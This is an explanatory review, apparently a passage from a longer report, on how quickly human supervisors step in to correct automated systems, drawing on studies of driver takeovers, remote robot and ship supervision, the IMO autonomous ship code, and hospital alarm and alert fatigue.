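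The slowest average in the data was 19.79 seconds, which the 2021 driving study dropped as an outlier. It came from an experiment in which the request to take over began a 60-second countdown, so drivers still had about 40 seconds left when they took over. In another experiment, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average. Much of the difference between the two averages probably reflects how long people chose to wait.

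A competing task can affect when people choose to step in. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* cites research in which drivers decided when to break off another task by weighing their goals in that task against their goals in driving. For example, a driver may notice the request to take the wheel but finish typing a sentence first. A louder alert would help this driver less than it would help one who had not heard the request.

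Traffic can make drivers respond later or sooner. In a few experiments, drivers took 0.49 seconds longer to respond in traffic than on an empty road, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the need to look around before acting. But *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter take-over times. Traffic gives a driver more to check but also makes waiting more dangerous, so the net effect may depend on the situations each set of studies used.

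Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied the decision to intervene when people had no competing task. Twenty-seven people each watched recordings of one simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each system by giving the robot a new point to head for. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a reference time, 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at a planned failure point.

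The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts. Novices mostly said they stepped in because the robot had stopped, was close to a wall or was returning to areas it had already covered. Experts said they gave it time to recover on its own and stepped in when its route became inefficient. One person in the intermediate group waited 10 to 20 seconds as a rule, because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time.

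Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from each intervention. Robots explored more ground with help from experts or intermediate users than when left alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better without human help. The later interventions were therefore often better, although waiting may not have been the reason. Experts also directed the robot away from the trouble spot, whereas novices and intermediate users often pointed it in an unhelpful direction.

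Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Only 19 people gave ratings, but if the pattern holds, a supervisor's confidence is a poor indicator of whether they stepped in at the right moment.

The p-value of 0.006 also makes the finding about timing look more certain than it is. The analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so one cautious or impatient person could count four times. This matters a lot in a group of five experts. The result is better treated as a promising lead than as an established difference.

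### Too little to do

People may also step in late because too little is happening. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, equal steps and report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, they missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it.

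Watching for something rare is tiring, and the mind wanders. A person who has seen nothing wrong for an hour may also stop expecting problems and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Part of the decline in reporting would then come from a change in how people decide, and they may have half-noticed some of the signals they didn't report. Wang and colleagues note that people who supervise vehicles must suddenly give a hazard their full attention after a long routine period has dulled it.

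The effect on intervention time is less certain than the effect on detection. Mackworth counted missed signals, each of which lasted only a moment. A stopped lorry stays in view and looks larger as the driver approaches, so a bored driver may notice it late rather than miss it. An increase in missed signals on a dial therefore cannot be used to calculate how many seconds late a driver will respond.

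The driving experiments do not show conclusively how long that delay is. Zhang and colleagues left the duration of automated driving and the driver's drowsiness out of their model because many studies had not recorded them. Times averaged 2.46 seconds in conditions with no other task and 2.82 seconds in conditions with one, whereas a simple theory of boredom would predict longer times without a task. But this comparison mixes different studies, and a short session gives people little time to get bored. The closest evidence is from a few experiments in which drivers had their eyes closed before the request. These drivers took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, and a driver who was fast asleep might take far longer.

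Partial automation may not always leave drivers with too little to do. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on workload as mixed. Their meta-analysis covers workload, where drivers look and how much they take up other tasks. These may cause drivers to intervene late, but they are not measures of when drivers intervene.

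Boredom may also make people step in later indirectly, by leading them to find something else to do. The operator in Tempe was watching television during a routine drive, which fits this explanation, although one crash is not enough to confirm it. If the explanation is right, a rule against phones would remove the distraction but not the boredom that led to it.

### Short sessions and expected failures

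Participants in these experiments knew that faults would occur. In Bahodi and colleagues' study, about 30 occurred in each two-and-a-half-minute session, so participants had no quiet period in which their attention could drift and no reason to think another fault unlikely. The study can show that warnings help people who are already looking for faults, but not how long someone would take to notice the first fault in a month.

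Drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they had to take over than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, so many of the average times include practised responses. A driver's first unexpected takeover in a real car is likely to take longer than those averages.

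Zhang and colleagues also warn that people may respond more slowly in a simulator because they feel little risk. Practice and low risk push the average times in opposite directions, so nobody can correct the laboratory times by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The published averages also exclude drivers who never responded. Bahodi and colleagues dropped one of their 22 participants, who had preferred to watch the robots rather than intervene. That may be reasonable in a study of reaction times, but an employer would want to know that someone chose not to intervene. Response times also varied more in conditions with longer averages, with a correlation of 0.82. A competing task that adds half a second to the average may therefore add much more to the slowest responses.

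Recordings from real roads avoid some of these problems but make it hard to know when to start timing. Wang and Zhou point out that when drivers take back control on their own initiative, there is often no request to time them from. They used the moment the assistance switched off as their reference point, but that moment does not show how long the driver had been looking elsewhere while the problem developed.

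## How much can a navigator or remote ship operator watch?

People who supervise ships often have minutes to intervene, while drivers have seconds. But ships turn and stop slowly, and a navigator has to watch the course, other vessels, the water depth, the weather and the engines.

### The officer of the watch

An officer of the watch runs the bridge, usually for four hours at a time. While the autopilot holds the heading, the officer looks out for other ships, checks the radar and the chart, answers the radio, deals with alerts and resets the watch alarm that checks whether anyone is awake. The officer also has to compare instruments, because one can fail without an obvious sign. This happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995 after its position display lost the satellite signal.

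Officers can learn some things about their ship without instruments. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a "ship sense" that comes partly from watching the sea and feeling the hull roll, pitch or slam into waves. An officer may therefore notice that the ship is labouring before any alert sounds.

Alerts can take up a small part of a watch and still come at a bad time. Suppose 16 alerts arrive at random over a four-hour watch and each takes the officer 1.5 minutes. Together they take 24 minutes, or 10 per cent of the watch. If the officer had no other duties, each alert would wait an average of 10 seconds, according to the simple queue formula.

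But these alerts would interrupt the lookout about once every 15 minutes, and an officer already plotting a course around another ship might delay responding to one. If eight of the 16 alerts came within ten minutes in a crowded channel, handling them would take 12 minutes.

### How long a captain takes to step in

When a problem is beyond the officer's experience or authority, the officer calls the captain. The captain arrives without knowing what is wrong and has to understand the situation before acting. A small crew resting on board an autonomous ship would be in a similar position if the ship called for help. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) used this similarity to estimate how long it might take to gain control. They surveyed 47 people with a captain's licence. Of these, 38 had received emergency calls to the bridge, an average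 of about 11 each over their careers.

On average, the respondents estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. The estimates barely correlated with the respondents' experience.

The captains recalled taking an average of 3.2 minutes to respond to their most recent emergency call, with a time budget of 10.3 minutes. For their most stressful call, they recalled taking 3.1 minutes, with a budget of 8.1. They responded about equally fast, but had 5 minutes to spare on the stressful call instead of 7. A captain who needed the full 10 minutes would have exceeded the average budget for a stressful call. Nine of the 47 said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, and a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

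These times start at the call, so they leave out any delay before the officer made it. The captains most often named avoiding a collision as their most stressful call, although they had probably dealt with such situations many times. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that officers may have called them too late. This is plausible, but the survey did not include the officers, and the captains were recalling events that may have happened years earlier.

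Captains rated the officer's explanation as more helpful than the bridge's automatic messages and alarms. For the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains judged the officer's handover of control effective, while 18 judged the messages and alarms effective and 11 judged them ineffective. On a ship without a watch officer, the person stepping in would at first have only the automatic information.

The captain's three minutes include walking to the bridge. For someone already in the control room, Wróbel and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 seconds or more, including a result for inland vessels. Twenty seconds is about nine times the 2.15 seconds that a driver with a visual task takes to respond to an urgent request. The comparison is loose because the driving figure covers only the time to the driver's first action.

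An operator in a remote centre would therefore probably need less time to respond than a captain in a cabin, but more than a driver. This applies only if the operator is at the desk and free to attend to the ship. An operator who is dealing with another vessel doesn't have to walk to the desk but may still respond minutes late.

### Supervising a ship from shore

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish two ways of operating a ship from shore. In remote control, the operator steers the ship in real time, while in remote supervision the operator monitors it and intervenes only when needed. Some supervisors are backups who follow the incoming information and can take over on their own initiative, while others stand by until the system signals that it needs help. If the system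 fails to detect a problem, a standby operator will not know to intervene.

An operator ashore can't feel the ship move or hear a change in the engine unless equipment on board transmits the motion and sound. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) cites earlier research which found that people on board got most of their information from sight, followed by balance, temperature, sound and smell. The article also points out that designers of remote centres have concentrated on navigation, although somebody has to monitor the engine room as well.

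In the article's own experiment, 16 marine engineers monitored a simulated engine room through two displays. One showed every reading, grouped by part of the engine. The other showed only the more important readings and put the rest in boxes that opened with a click. Each engineer completed four sessions of nine and a half minutes, with two faults per session. Each fault lasted two minutes, and response time ran from the start of the fault until the engineer named an abnormal reading aloud.

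With the full display, the engineers responded significantly faster to two of the four faults, a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked air filter on the turbocharger, and recognised them significantly more often. There was no significant difference for the other two faults. The simpler display always included at least one reading that could reveal each fault, so the engineers could notice it without opening a box. *Advancing maritime technology* suggests that the boxes narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. The engineers rated the simpler display as more demanding in the sessions with the pump and filter faults.

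The result for the air filter is stronger than the one for the pump. The p-values for the pump were 0.042 for response time and 0.046 for recognition, which is weak evidence given that there were eight comparisons. The researchers measured recognition with a yes-or-no question about whether that part of the engine was working adequately, so a guess had an even chance of being right. When an engineer did not respond within two minutes, they recorded a response time of two minutes, which kept the misses in the average but counted each one at its shortest possible delay.

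The engineers had only one ship to watch and no other tasks, and they knew faults were likely. Even so, the layout of the readings affected whether they noticed a fault. An estimate of how many ships a person can supervise therefore applies only to the display used in making that estimate.

### One ship or three

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a single experiment that tested several influences on remote supervision. Thirty-two people, some of them gamers and some navigators, supervised simulated ships. Each person intervened twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover.

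The researchers varied four other conditions in addition to the participants' background:

| Condition | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Boredom changed, with minor effects on performance |
| Ships to supervise | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
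| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

The 20-second condition gave participants about as much time as a person already in the control room needs to gain control, according to estimates cited by Wróbel and colleagues. An operator who needed the full 20 seconds would have had no time left for the ship to respond. Poorer performance under that limit is to be expected and is not evidence of carelessness.

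Decision support might help operators understand a problem or choose a response faster. It can also do harm if its advice is wrong and the operator follows it without checking. Veitch and colleagues report a benefit from their system in their scenarios, but a different system would need its own test.

Five conditions with two alternatives each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If the researchers divided people evenly, each comparison in the table was between two groups of 16. Groups of that size can reveal a large effect of adding ships, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about a small effect, such as the effect of monitoring time. They also provide little evidence about how conditions interact, such as whether decision support helps more with three ships than with one.

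The longer monitoring period was 30 minutes, an eighth of a four-hour watch, so the small effect of monitoring time does not show that operators can stay alert for a whole watch. In Mackworth's experiments with the clock-like dial, people missed more signals after the first half-hour. Participants in this experiment may have become bored but finished monitoring before boredom affected their work much.

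All participants did the handover before the takeover, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of an alert from the effect of practice. By the takeover, they had already seen one critical event and had reason to expect another. In Bahodi and colleagues' robot experiment, watching more machines slowed people mainly when they had no warnings. If the same is true of ships, adding vessels would delay takeovers more than handovers.

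*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) also compared supervising one ship with supervising three, in two simulation exercises with gamers and navigators. Participants experienced a higher workload with three ships. The display affected how well navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly difficult for the gamers. The finding that gamers and navigators performed about equally well may therefore not hold for every display.

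In both experiments, supervising three ships took more effort than supervising one, even when automation did the steering. Because they compared only one ship with three, the experiments don't establish a safe maximum or show whether performance declines steadily or drops suddenly as ships are added.

### The proposal for six ships

MUNIN, a European Union research project on unmanned cargo ships, planned for each operator to monitor six ships. The ships would steer themselves for most of an ocean voyage and regularly send information to a control centre on shore. The operator's workstation had a dashboard for each ship, with nine panels for subjects such as sailing. A green flag meant everything was normal, a yellow flag meant something needed attention but perhaps not immediate action, and a red flag meant the situation was critical. The operator had to open further layers of information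 to find the cause of a red flag.

A supervisor could help the operator by redistributing work and calling in an engineer or a captain. The captain was expected to make the final decision. For precise steering, the operator and captain would move to a separate room with a joystick and a projected chart.

Man and colleagues tested a prototype of this centre over two days with four experienced navigators and one ship's engineer, who took turns in the different roles. The participants prepared for about two hours, including one hour of instruction and practice on the system. The five scenarios were two engine faults, a ship that broke the collision rules, heavy weather, and a difficult approach to an anchorage where a crew would board.

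Problems arose at several steps between an alert and an intervention. One operator missed an alarm while doing several things at once, and participants said they would probably miss alarms that made no sound. Others noticed a problem but did not realise how urgent it was. Some alarms left too little time to react because their thresholds were unsuitable. Operators also wanted cameras and sound from the ship so they could check what the screens showed.

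The operators differed in how soon they asked for help. During an engine failure, the operator lacked the technical knowledge to fix it and soon asked for the engineer. In the collision scenario, the operator believed he could handle it himself and later admitted that he had called the captain late. He had no rule for when he had to call. The captain then had to learn what was happening from the operator and the shared screens before making a decision, much as captains do when they arrive on a real bridge.

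Man and colleagues conclude that alarms should come earlier ashore than on board, because people ashore need more time to understand the situation. They also recommend showing how a problem is developing. A yellow flag, for example, looks the same whether an engine temperature has been steady for an hour or will reach a dangerous level in two minutes.

The trial does not show whether six ships are too many. It had five participants, software that was still under development, and no comparison with a smaller number of ships. Someone might have missed the same alarm with only one dashboard. The designers had chosen the figure of six before anyone tested it.

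*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes another set of trials, in which six people monitored simulated unmanned cargo ships. The prototype they used was built on a complete ship's bridge system, so unfinished equipment was less likely to explain any difficulties. Participants still reached the limits of what they could perceive, and the article concludes that such problems can remain even when designers combine components they assume to be reliable.

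The case for giving one operator six ships is that an automated ship on the open ocean seldom needs help. In an invented example, the operator's desk is staffed day and night, each ship needs help once a day on average, at random, and each problem takes 30 minutes to handle. Six ships would then take up three hours of work a day, a utilisation of 12.5 per cent. But in about one case in ten, or about four times a week, another ship would need help before the operator had finished with the first. With three ships, this would happen less than once a week.

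On average, the second ship would wait 15 minutes for the operator to finish. The captains in the survey recalled having 8 to 10 minutes available in emergencies, so for many such calls the operator would have to leave the first ship or find a colleague. The MUNIN centre had a supervisor to organise that help. The number of ships per operator therefore depends on both the operator's average workload and how quickly a second qualified person can step in.

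The example also assumes that problems are independent, which would not be true of six ships in one storm. A sensible trial of the proposal would give two ships problems at the same time and measure how long the second one waited.

### The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code applies to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and took effect on 1 July 2026. It is non-mandatory, so governments can apply it and learn from it before any binding version exists. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

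IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the code, which is not mandatory and so states what "should" happen. Crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should be able to understand what its systems report, check their decisions, and intervene or override them if required. The code defines override as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. Every ship, whatever its mode of operation, should also have a human master who has the means to intervene but need not be on board.

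Under the code, operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take responsibility, and the software should let them take control quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption. These provisions do not set a number of seconds, which is reasonable because the code covers both open oceans and crowded channels. But a shipowner and a regulator could disagree about whether 20 seconds is ample, and the evidence from Veitch and colleagues is a reason to doubt that it is.

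The code's provisions on manning documents set no maximum number of ships. A remote centre that operates several ships should have a separate minimum manning document for each one, and a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every national authority that issued one of those documents should approve the plan. The code gives the example of a centre that is approved to control one ship and then adds a second. The authority may need to review the assumptions behind the original approval, because operators who could manage one ship may not be able to manage two.

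Two provisions make it harder to justify basing staffing on average workload. Under the first, safe manning decisions should account for equipment failures and emergencies as well as normal operation. Under the second, operators should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. An operator busy with one ship would struggle to meet that second standard for five others unless colleagues were available.

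If a ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a predefined fallback state and be able to notify its operators. A safe automatic manoeuvre could give a busy operator more time, provided the fallback state remains safe while the ship waits.

The code could also help fill some gaps in the evidence. Remote operators should take part in testing under realistic conditions before a system is certified. Ships should keep electronic data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. Investigators could use these records to measure how long real operators took to respond to alerts and how many other ships they were supervising at the time. To find out why a response was slow, they would still need to know what the operator was looking at and doing.

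## How long do hospital alarms wait, and why?

Hospital researchers can time responses directly by combining monitor logs with video of nurses who have other patients to look after, whereas Wróbel and colleagues had to rely on captains' memories of emergency calls.

Much of this research is about alarm fatigue, the idea that people who hear many alarms become desensitised and respond slowly or not at all. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 serious alarm-related incidents between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal, according to *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* (Seok, Cho and colleagues, 2023). In 2013 the Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in such incidents. But there was then little direct evidence from hospitals that frequent alarms slow people's responses.

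### More alarms, slower responses

Bonafide and colleagues studied video of 36 nurses and 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1 per cent in intensive care and 99.0 per cent on the general ward were not actionable. The researchers timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. These alarms warned of a life-threatening heart rhythm or a vital sign outside its limits. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care, where a nurse usually had one or two patients, and 9.8 minutes on the ward, where a nurse usually had two to four. No technicians screened the alarms first.

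For each of these alarms, they also counted the same patient's non-actionable alarms in the previous 120 minutes. They excluded alarms from the first two hours of each recording, which had no full count, leaving 647 alarms.

| Unit, and non-actionable alarms in the previous 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
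| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response was ten times longer after 80 or more non-actionable alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median was shortest after 80 or more, but the slowest quarter of those responses took almost an hour or longer. That quarter is only about 15 alarms, so one or two long absences could explain these delays. A statistical model fitted to all the response times estimated a rise from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

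Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would several other things. A nurse who is busy with a very sick child may respond slowly to everyone else. Slow responses could also cause high alarm counts, because a sensor that slips while the nurse is away may keep setting off false alarms until someone fixes it. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and they called for a larger study that could.

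### A larger study finds no such link

The same research group published that study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017, using 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses on one medical unit. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. After adjustment for other factors, the median response time was 10.4 minutes when the nurse was outside the room. The comparisons below come from Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017).

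| Faster responses | Median | Slower responses | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | Alarm for another condition | 10.4 min |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | Nurse has two or more | 10.6 min |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 min |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 min | Patient on another service | 11.1 min |
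| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 min | No such alarm | 10.7 min |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | Family in the room | 11.7 min |

Response times also rose by 15 per cent with each hour of the nurse's shift. At that rate, they would more than double in six hours. But the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous 120 minutes, which had seemed important in the first study, was not associated with response time.

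The queue model would predict the difference between one patient and two or more, since a nurse with a second patient may be with that patient when an alarm sounds. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* said they prioritize emergency patients' alarms when staff are short.

Nurses have little choice but to let some alarms wait. The 2017 recordings averaged about 21 alarms per child per hour. If a nurse had three such children and spent two minutes checking each alarm, checking one hour's alarms would take more than two hours. The actual time is shorter because nurses are already in the room for many alarms, but going to every one would still leave little time for anything else.

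Family presence probably matters for a different reason. A parent at the bedside can call for help, so the nurse has less need to go and look. However, a considerable number of nurses in a Dutch neonatal unit said in a questionnaire that they respond faster when parents are there. This is a self-report, not a measured time, but it suggests that the Philadelphia result may not apply everywhere.

### Why the two studies disagree

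The first study measured exposure by counting alarms from the patient whose monitor was now sounding, while the second counted alarms the nurse had been exposed to. A nurse who has checked one child's loose sensor five times has good reason to expect the sixth alarm to be false too. Having heard many alarms in general is a much weaker reason to ignore a particular one. Both results could therefore be right if nurses learn which patients produce harmless alarms without becoming less responsive to alarms in general.

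The second study also adjusted for other influences, which may have removed a link that was really due to workload or illness. It included no intensive care unit, where the first study found the clearest slowing in median response time. Because the studies differed in their counts, adjustments and units, the published results can't show which difference made the link disappear. Recalculating the 2017 results with the first study's count, with and without the adjustments, would help separate their effects.

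A null result doesn't rule out alarm fatigue either. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, use recent exposure as a proxy for acute alarm fatigue, which builds up within hours. A two-hour count would not show desensitisation over months or years, or a build-up over a whole shift, although the build-up might be part of the 15 per cent rise per hour.

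The published comparisons don't establish that years of alarms make nurses slower to respond, although the news report *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (HealthDay, 2017) treated that explanation as settled. More experienced nurses did respond more slowly. This could be because years of alarms had dulled them, because they had become better at recognising harmless alarms, or because newer nurses were unsure and went to every alarm. The slowdown with each hour of a shift is just as ambiguous, because a nurse late in a shift is more tired but also knows the patients better.

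Seok and colleagues surveyed 90 intensive care nurses in Seoul and found no significant correlation between alarm-fatigue scores and mental workload. Nurses who already knew the term "alarm fatigue" scored higher than those who didn't, so familiarity with the idea may influence the answers. The survey can't show whether workload or fatigue delays responses, because it recorded no response times and a nurse can feel worn out by alarms and still answer them promptly.

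### Alarms that end before anyone arrives

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a Dutch study, followed ten premature babies in private rooms for 2,369 hours and photographed the doorways every five seconds. The nurses received every critical alarm on a handheld device. A nurse arrived within 90 seconds for 26 per cent of the alarms that occurred when no nurse was in the room.

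The Dutch nurses in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness* were probably no faster than those in Philadelphia. Their median response time of 55 seconds makes them look much faster, but it includes only responses within 90 seconds. Since 74 per cent of alarms were still unanswered by then, the median for all alarms must be longer. In the first Philadelphia study, intensive care nurses had reached a quarter of the potentially critical alarms within about 48 seconds.

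Many of the alarms stopped before anyone could have walked to the room. Alarms for low blood oxygen lasted a median of 10 seconds, and alarms for a slow heartbeat lasted a median of 6. The odds of a response within 90 seconds rose by 15 per cent for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. At that rate, if an alarm had a 26 per cent chance of a response within 90 seconds, one that lasted a minute longer would have about a 35 per cent chance. Waiting a few seconds to see whether an alarm stops is therefore an easy way to sort alarms, and nurses seem to use it.

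Nurses also took the type of alarm and the baby's condition into account. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a prompt response were 47 per cent higher for a slow heartbeat and 65 per cent lower for a ventilator alarm. Differences between babies explained 30 per cent of the variation in responsiveness. Nurses responded less readily to babies with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips, and more readily to those with a serious infection or a brain haemorrhage. One baby with chronic lung disease produced 1,573 of the recorded alarms, and someone who saw only that baby's record might conclude that the nurses had stopped responding to alarms.

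Nurses who expect a low-oxygen alarm to stop by itself may be right nearly every time, but when they are wrong, they have very little time to act. The article cites research on babies born at 27 weeks or earlier, in which oxygen shortages of more than a minute were associated with death and later disability. The monitor waited 10 seconds before sounding a low-oxygen alarm, and even the prompt responses took a median of 56 seconds. If a baby's oxygen did not recover by itself, a nurse responding at that speed would usually arrive after the minute had passed.

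Nurses in the survey also said they were slower to respond to alarms when caring for another baby or preparing medicines. This delay comes from being busy rather than from judging the alarm harmless.

### Repeated reminders to doctors

Alerts on a doctor's screen allow a more direct test of what "fatigue" might mean. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two explanations. In cognitive overload, people receive more information than they have time to sort, so they dismiss important alerts along with unimportant ones. In desensitisation, people respond less to an alert as they get used to seeing it. Reducing the number of uninformative alerts would address overload, while a new, more eye-catching design might address desensitisation.

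The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The system issued about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers measured whether clinicians accepted an alert, not how long they took to respond.

Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. For the median clinician, about a quarter of reminders were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had each year made no difference to acceptance.

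To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance after launch. This favours overload as the explanation, but the test was small. In another study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50 per cent to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

Annual patient numbers are a poor measure of how rushed a doctor is on a given afternoon, so the study provides only weak evidence that workload doesn't matter. It estimated the effect of extra reminders by comparing clinicians with one another, and those who receive more may differ in other ways. For example, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which a simple overload theory would not predict. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug warnings, so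 that rate had almost no room to fall and could reveal little.

Dismissing a repeated alert may also be sensible. If a patient refused a flu vaccine in October, the doctor learns nothing new from the same reminder in November. The timing of an alert also matters. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the resuscitation status, which was not a priority then.

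### When an alarm belongs to everyone

The 2025 study of Swedish emergency departments found only a small slowdown as alarms became more frequent. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Johansson and colleagues estimate that the median for high-severity alarms rose by 1 second with every 128 additional alarms an hour, and the median for low-severity alarms rose by 1 second with every 4.8. The busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. Doubling that would add about 1 second to the response time for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones.

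Staff seem to keep up their response to severe alarms and let minor ones wait. But confirming an alarm only means pressing a button, which is not the same as assessing the patient. Low-severity alarms go silent when the reading returns to normal but stay on the system until someone confirms them, so some of the long times may be for problems that had already passed. The researchers also could not measure how many alarms each nurse had heard.

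Their 20 interviews suggest that alarms may wait because each person assumes someone else will respond, which can happen without fatigue or a judgement about the patient. Everyone in the area could hear the alarms, but no one was specifically assigned to watch the central monitors. Most participants thought the whole team shared responsibility, and one physician said that when the nurse was away, colleagues might leave an alarm because they thought it was someone else's problem.

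### Reasonable judgement or inattention?

When the 2017 study appeared, two commentators, Sowan and Reed, called the response times "astonishing", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. But the delays had endangered none of the 100 children, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' intuition had been correct.

An inattentive nurse would respond about as slowly to a child in trouble as to a loose sensor. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports an average response to actionable alarms of under one minute, which the hospital takes as a sign that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms were important. The overall median of 10.4 minutes can't show whether nurses respond faster to actionable alarms, because only one alarm in 235 was actionable. The median would hardly change even if nurses took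 an hour to respond to each of those.

That is the best evidence for the nurses' judgement, but it rests on at most 50 alarms. A prompt response may also make an alarm more likely to count as actionable. A nurse who arrives in 30 seconds may give oxygen to a child who would have recovered without it ten minutes later. The first study reduced this problem by including alarms that should have led to treatment but didn't, although reviewers had to recognise them on video. The absence of harm among 100 children also doesn't prove that the delays were safe. Even if 3 per cent of such children came to harm, a sample of 100 would include no harmed children about one time in 20.

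Another way to tell judgement from inattention is to check whether the nurse noticed the alarm. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses, who explained their decisions aloud. The nurses noticed 45 alarms while outside the patient's room and went to 15 of them. They decided not to go to the other 30, for reasons that were mostly sound. They most often said that the alarm had been brief, that family or a colleague was with the patient, or that they had just checked the patient.

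In the sessions with complete monitor data, the monitors logged 483 alarms and the observers recorded 175 responses. For the other 308 alarms, there is no evidence that a nurse made a decision. Some alarms may have been too short to notice, and the observers may have missed some responses. On two occasions, though, a nurse with several monitored patients said she could not hear the others' alarms from inside a patient's room. A nurse can therefore make good decisions about the alarms she hears and still miss others because she is in another patient's room.

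A ward could find out whether a nurse missed an unanswered alarm or judged it harmless by asking the nurse, soon afterwards, which patient it came from, what it was about and why they did not respond. A nurse who had judged it harmless should be able to answer, and a reviewer could compare the reason with the video and the patient's readings. If the nurse had missed the alarm, the ward would need to make it easier to hear or give the nurse fewer competing duties. A louder alarm would not help a nurse who had noticed it and misjudged it, but information about the patient's condition might.

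## How does trust change whether and when people step in?

The errors people have seen a system make can change both how they respond to its alerts (compliance) and how much they leave it unchecked when it gives no alert (reliance).

### False alarms and missed problems

Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in articles published in 2001 and 2004. In his account, false alarms weaken compliance, so people who have answered several of them answer the next alert late or ignore it, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Missed problems weaken reliance, because people who know the system can stay silent during a fault keep checking for themselves. They catch more of what the system misses but have less attention for their other work.

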